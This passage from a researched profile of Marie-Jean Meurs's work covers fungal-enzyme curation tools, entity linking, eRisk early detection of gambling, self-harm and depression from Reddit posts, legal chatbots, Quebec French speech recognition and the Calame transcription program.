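Both Concordia tools supported mycoCLAP, a public database of fungal enzymes that act on plant material. The database had 804 enzymes from 226 species in December 2014, up from 453 enzymes in 2011, according to Strasser, McDonnell and colleagues (2015) in *mycoCLAP, the database for characterized lignocellulose-active proteins of fungal origin*.

Biologists needed such a collection because they could sequence genes much faster than they could test enzymes. More than 400 fungal genomes were complete or in progress, and many seemed to contain 200 to 600 genes for enzymes that break down plants. A researcher with a new gene can search mycoCLAP for the most similar tested enzyme and use its properties as a first guess.

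For this to work, the entries must be reliable. Curators accept an enzyme only if its sequence is in a public repository, a laboratory has tested its activity, a peer-reviewed journal has published its properties, and it works outside the cell. They search PubMed every week and review the full articles themselves. mycoSORT helps them choose papers, and mycoMINE helps them find the facts in those papers. It is unclear how many of the 804 entries were made with help from either tool.

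The tools work differently because the group built them at different times. According to Strasser and colleagues, mycoMINE relies on rules because there were too few annotated papers to learn from when curation began. By the time of the triage study, the curators' decisions had provided thousands of labelled examples.

### SemLinker: deciding what a name refers to

During the same years, Meurs also worked on entity linking, the task of deciding which person, place or organisation a name refers to. Her collaborators were Eric Charton, Michel Gagnon and Ludovic Jean-Louis at Polytechnique Montréal. Their system, SemLinker, uses an existing program to list possible Wikipedia pages for each name, then re-ranks them using the other names in the document. "IBM", for example, can mean the computer company or the International Brotherhood of Magicians. If the document also mentions Thomas Watson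 Jr., a former president of the company, SemLinker counts how often his Wikipedia page links to each candidate and how many links and categories the pages have in common. It multiplies the first number by ten and the second by two, adds the results, and ranks the candidate with the higher total above the other.

In *Mutual Disambiguation for Entity Linking*, Charton, Meurs and colleagues (2014) report that re-ranking and related corrections raised their system's F-measure from 0.626 to 0.695 on the questions of a 2012 competition, where the best system had scored 0.730. However, the team had used those questions to develop the system, SemLinker. In *SemLinker system for KBP2013*, Charton, Meurs and colleagues (2013) report that it scored 0.596 on new questions, barely above the median of 0.588 for 26 teams. It scored well above the median for people but below it for places, and the team attributed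 the low score for places to a rule that had worked only on the development data.

Meurs developed a later version with Almeida, Jean-Louis and Charton that also finds the names in a text and combines the results of two linking programs. On the 2014 competition's test data, the best combination raised the F-measure for links from 0.511 to 0.525. The group released the code in Meurs, Almeida and colleagues (2016), *SemLinker, a Modular and Open Source Framework for Named Entity Discovery and Linking*. That paper lists UQAM as Meurs's address, so she had moved there by 2016.

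## Research at UQAM: mental health, law, Quebec French and AI in society

At UQAM, Meurs has worked longest on finding signs of mental health problems in what people write online. Her first paper on the subject, in 2016, was about triaging posts on a mental health forum, a task much like sorting biology papers at Concordia. The next year her team entered eRisk, an annual competition in early risk detection. An online bibliography of her work lists a paper for every edition from 2017 to 2024 except 2019.

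### Deciding early from a stream of posts

The data come from Reddit, a discussion site. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2021) explain in *Overview of eRisk 2021* that a server sends each team one post per user at a time, in chronological order. Before the next posts arrive, the team must score each user's level of risk and decide whether to raise an alert. An alert is final, but a team that has not raised one can do so later.

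Someone whose first post is "lost everything again last night" might be talking about a video game or a serious gambling problem. The next 20 posts would probably make it clear which, but a warning is more useful if it comes early.

Risk detection differs from diagnosis, which requires a clinician to examine the person. The labels in eRisk are also weaker than medical records. In the self-harm task, the positive training examples are users who had explicitly mentioned harming themselves, so someone who self-harmed but never wrote about it could be labelled negative. Parapar and colleagues expect that in practice an expert would review the users with the highest scores and decide what to do.

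### Problem gambling: the 2021 entry

*Early Detection of Signs of Pathological Gambling, Self-Harm and Depression* (Maupomé, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry by Meurs's team, which competes as RELAI. Of the 2,348 users in the gambling task, 164 (7 percent) were positive. The organisers provided no labelled training examples, so the team used a self-assessment questionnaire for gamblers, with 20 yes-or-no questions, and 199 gamblers' testimonials from a help website.

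The team compared these texts with the Reddit posts using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and describes each text by its share of each group. Half of the model's training text came from two Reddit forums for problem gamblers and half from users in an earlier eRisk control group. The distance between two texts with topic shares p and q is:

H(p, q) = √(½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

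This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical shares and 1 for texts with no topic in common. Suppose the only topics are gambling, money and sport, and the questionnaire's shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A user with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.08, while one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 is at 0.52.

The team set the alert threshold at the largest distance between the questionnaire and any testimonial. A second version did not use the questionnaire. Its threshold was the largest distance between any two testimonials, and it raised an alert if a user was closer than that to any testimonial.

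The table compares the better run of each version with the best run from UNSL, a rival team. ERDE5 is an error score, so lower is better.

| System | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Median posts before a correct alert | ERDE5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELAI, questionnaire | 0.138 | 0.988 | 0.243 | 1 | 0.048 |
| RELAI, testimonials only | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.132 | 1 | 0.066 |
| UNSL | 0.586 | 0.939 | 0.721 | 11 | 0.073 |

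The questionnaire version found 162 of the 164 gamblers, but it flagged roughly half of all users. The other version flagged nearly everyone. The thresholds are probably the cause, since one unusual testimonial is enough to make them very loose.

Even so, the questionnaire version had the best ERDE5 of all 26 runs, although it was only eighth by F-measure. In ERDE5, a missed gambler costs 1 and a false alarm costs only 0.07, the share of positive users. A correct alert after k posts costs:

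1 / (1 + e^(5 − k))

The penalty for a correct alert is 0.02 after one post and 0.998 after 11, when it is almost as large as the penalty for a miss. The score is the average penalty over all users. A system that never raised an alert would score 0.070, slightly better than UNSL's 0.073, even though UNSL found 94 percent of the gamblers. First place on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a system is useful. Parapar and colleagues themselves object that the penalty rises too quickly, and report several other measures.

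RELAI's risk scores were much better than its alerts. The ten users with the highest scores were all gamblers, both after 100 posts and after 1,000. The topic distances ranked the users sensibly, so a stricter threshold might have removed many of the false alarms.

The self-harm task did have training data, but the team had a similar problem. Four of its five runs had a recall above 0.85 and a precision below 0.25. The fifth reached a precision of 0.49 but found only 28 percent of the positive users. Maupomé and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to the smaller share of positive users in the test set, 10.5 percent compared with 19 percent in the training set.

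### Estimating the severity of depression

eRisk also has a task in which a system reads a person's posts and predicts that person's answers to the Beck Depression Inventory. This questionnaire has 21 items, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 63. The 2020 edition provided the answers of 20 people for training and tested systems on 70 others.

Twenty people are too few for a model to learn a direct link between posts and questionnaire answers. In *Early Mental Health Risk Assessment through Writing Styles, Topics and Neural Models*, Maupomé, Armstrong and colleagues (2020) therefore borrowed a method from authorship attribution, which estimates whether the same person wrote two texts. Such a model can learn from posts that have no questionnaire answers attached. The team's best version predicted a new user's answers from those of people who wrote about similar topics.

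This version had the best score of any entry for the total, 83.15 percent, which corresponds to an average error of nearly 11 points on the 63-point scale. The moderate category runs only from 19 to 29, so an error of this size often puts a person in the wrong category. The system chose the right one of the four categories for 24 of the 70 people, one more than it would have by calling everyone mildly depressed.

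The team's best run in 2021 scored similarly, with 80.27 percent for the total and 36 percent for the category. Maupomé and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on which people are in the training set. They suspect that similarity between texts is not enough to indicate similar symptoms, and suggest adding manual annotation or existing knowledge about depression. The 2020 paper repeats the organisers' judgement that the previous year's systems were far from an effective screening tool.

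In 2023, Maupomé, Soulas and colleagues instead had to search 3.8 million sentences from 3,107 Reddit users for those most relevant to each item of the depression questionnaire. A reader can check a sentence much more easily than a predicted score. Maupomé, Ferstler and colleagues (2024) used lightweight methods to limit computation, as in most of the team's earlier work. In *Détecter des comportements associés aux troubles alimentaires*, Ferstler, Lavoie and Meurs (2025) turned to eating disorders and compared several ways of summarising a person's posts for a neural network, such as counting the topics in them.

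Other researchers now also use posts by people around the user. In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined each user's posts with those of the people most closely connected to them. This improved early detection by 15 percent over using the user's posts alone.

But half of the 1,000 users in their study were positive, which is far from the proportions on a real site. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of the people at risk and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If half of the users are at risk, its precision is 0.90. If 7 percent are at risk, as in the gambling task, the same detector's precision falls to 0.40.

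### Label quality in suicide-risk data

All these scores also depend on the labels. Experts in suicide risk are expensive, so researchers often pay online crowd workers to label posts. In 2022, Meurs and her colleagues studied how this affects a model. According to ScioWire's summary, *On the influence of annotation quality in suicidal risk assessment from text*, they applied influence functions to a model trained on a corpus with labels from both crowd workers and experts.

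An influence function estimates how much a model's answer would change if one training example counted for less, without retraining the model. If a model rates an alarming post as low risk, for example, researchers can find the training posts that contributed to this rating and check whether their labels are wrong. According to ScioWire, the experiments showed the method's potential for analysing label quality. It could save experts time, because they would need to review only the most influential posts.

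Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram write in *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection* (2025) that many studies in this field still use pre-labelled data without examining how people labelled it, and that most of the data is in English.

### Predicting rulings and answering legal questions

Meurs's work on law includes *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Justice: Limitations and Perspectives* (2018). Predictive justice means using past rulings to estimate how a court will decide a new case. Critics point out that a program trained on past rulings learns what judges decided, whether or not they were right, and may repeat their biases. When a law is new, there are no past rulings for the program to learn from. A person who loses a case can also expect a legal reason from the judge, which a probability does not provide. The best reply is that lawyers already estimate a client's chances from earlier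 cases. A program that does this more cheaply could help people decide whether to settle, provided that a judge still decides the cases that go to court.

Her other legal project gave people information instead of predictions. *Improving Access to Justice with Legal Chatbots* (2020), which she wrote with Marc Queudot and Éric Charton, her former collaborator on SemLinker, presents two chatbots. One uses government data to answer questions about immigration to Canada, and the other informs bank employees about legal matters in their work. Both rely on classification, so such a system has to treat "Can my wife work while I study?" and "Is my spouse allowed to have a job?" as the same question.

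A new chatbot has few examples of how people phrase each question. In 2022, Meurs co-published two papers on generating paraphrases to make up for this shortage. One uses back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into another language and back to get a different wording. During her doctorate, she wrote rules to label training data for a similar reason.

### Recognising Quebec French

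Speech recognition programs learn mostly from widely spoken varieties of a language and can do worse on regional accents. To help with this, Maison, Soulas and Meurs (2025) introduced a corpus of Quebec French in *CEREALES*. The recordings come from the Viens Commission, a public inquiry held in 2017 and 2018 into relations between Indigenous peoples and certain public services in Quebec. The corpus contains spontaneous speech and is balanced between women and men. The team cleaned the transcripts and aligned them with the audio.

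Maison and colleagues report that the corpus contains more than 600 hours, but Soulas, Ferstler and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Calame*, report 346 hours from about 300 speakers. The lower figure may cover only the part with usable transcripts.

Soulas and colleagues further trained several existing models on 50 hours of the corpus. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The character error rate is the same calculation for letters. The table gives four of the eight results after training.

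| Model | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 1,550 | 13.38% | 8.68% |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 584 | 13.61% | 6.98% |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 14.61% | 9.32% |
| LeBenchmark 14k | 319 | 14.96% | 7.55% |

Before this training, OpenAI's Whisper models had an average word error rate of 19.26 percent. The three that the team trained further averaged 13.9 percent afterwards. If both averages cover the same models, the training cut the error rate by more than a quarter.

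The top two models are effectively tied, because Soulas and colleagues consider a difference significant only above 0.5 points. They prefer w2v-BERT, which is much smaller. It also has a lower character error rate, so its wrong words tend to be closer to the right ones, which makes a transcript easier to correct.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the accent. The training and test recordings are from the same inquiry, so the models could also have adapted to its rooms, microphones and vocabulary. Serrand, Boulianne and Morsli (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Large Pretrained Multilingual Models on Québec French Speech Recognition* that they cannot separate these causes in their own corpus, which comes from two other Quebec inquiries.

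On those recordings, the best publicly available model, a version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 8.2 percent without further training. This result isn't directly comparable with those of Meurs's models, because the recordings are different. A model with only 29 million parameters, trained from scratch on 782 hours of Quebec French, did equally well. But two versions of Whisper that other developers had adapted to French in general did worse than the original, with error rates of 9.2 and 10.1 percent against 8.4. This supports the case for collecting regional speech, because further training on French in general may not help.

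Meurs has also worked on written French. In 2022 she took part in a project on simplifying news articles for the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. Simpler articles could help people who are learning French.

### Calame, a free transcription program

Calame transcribes recordings and marks who is speaking. Meurs's team designed it for researchers who record long interviews and don't know how to program. It can run entirely on the user's own computer. Many commercial services require sending recordings to another company, which may be impossible when an interview is confidential.

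Transcribing an hour of audio and separating the speakers took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer with a recent graphics card, and 91 minutes on a laptop that used only its main processor. The first stable version still uses Whisper medium because it runs on most recent personal computers. The team plans to let users choose other models in the next version.

More than ten people, mostly in the humanities, social sciences and law, have tested the program since July 2025. They estimate that it cuts transcription time by a factor of two to three, so a ten-hour job takes between three and five hours. The team has not yet measured the savings properly. Calcul Québec supports the project. As the organization's scientific director, Meurs had described a need for research computing that people can use without programming, and the program meets that need.

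### Collaborators and students

Diego Maupomé is first author on the team's eRisk papers from 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024, and Thomas Soulas has worked on eRisk, CEREALES and Calame. Sébastien Mosser, who moved from UQAM to McMaster University in Ontario, is another frequent co-author.

It is unclear which of her co-authors Meurs supervised. Lucas Maison, the first author of the CEREALES paper, was a doctoral student at Avignon, in the laboratory where Meurs had written her thesis. Avignon University's *[PhD defence] 24/10/2025* (2025) names Yannick Estève and François Capman as his supervisors. His thesis, which includes CEREALES, is about making speech recognition robust to accents, noise and differences between speakers.

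Meurs has also worked with some of Montreal's best-known machine-learning researchers. She co-wrote *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) with Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup and others. The paper proposes a way for a program to learn to describe its surroundings in terms of separate things. If the program can change one thing while leaving the rest almost unchanged, it should represent that thing separately. For example, a robot that can push a ball without affecting a lamp has a reason to represent the ball and the lamp separately.

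### HumanIA and her public statements

HumanIA, the UQAM group that Meurs co-founded in 2017, studies AI from several disciplines. *Leveraging Human Intelligence Within AI*, a promotional page about UQAM from Innovations of the World, describes the group as determined to put the common good first in AI research. Meurs was its coordinator in January 2020, according to CIRST. By late 2025 she described herself as contributing to its coordination, so she probably shares the job now. It is unclear who founded the group with her and what projects it has in 2026.

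Her public statements are mostly about who can use computing and on what terms. In June 2020 she told Calcul Québec that its resources let researchers work in conditions that "ensure independence and promote the sharing of results". In the 2026 Calame paper, Meurs and her co-authors make a similar case against commercial transcription services, which they write are often limited and expensive and do not respect data sovereignty, meaning people's control over their own data.

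They also argue that general multilingual systems handle less-resourced languages poorly and tend to impose patterns based mainly on English grammar. Serrand and colleagues' results only partly support this, since the general versions of Whisper did better than those adapted to French.

The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, supports Meurs through a research chair on the discoverability of scientific content in French, or how easily people can find it. In *Multilinguisme et IA au Canada*, a talk at the French research agency CNRS on 25 November 2025, Meurs and Laperrière (2025) discussed the promises and limits of AI for making this content easier to find. They noted that French speakers make up 84.1 percent of Quebec's population but only 22 percent of Canada's, and that all three families of Indigenous languages in Quebec are in danger of disappearing.
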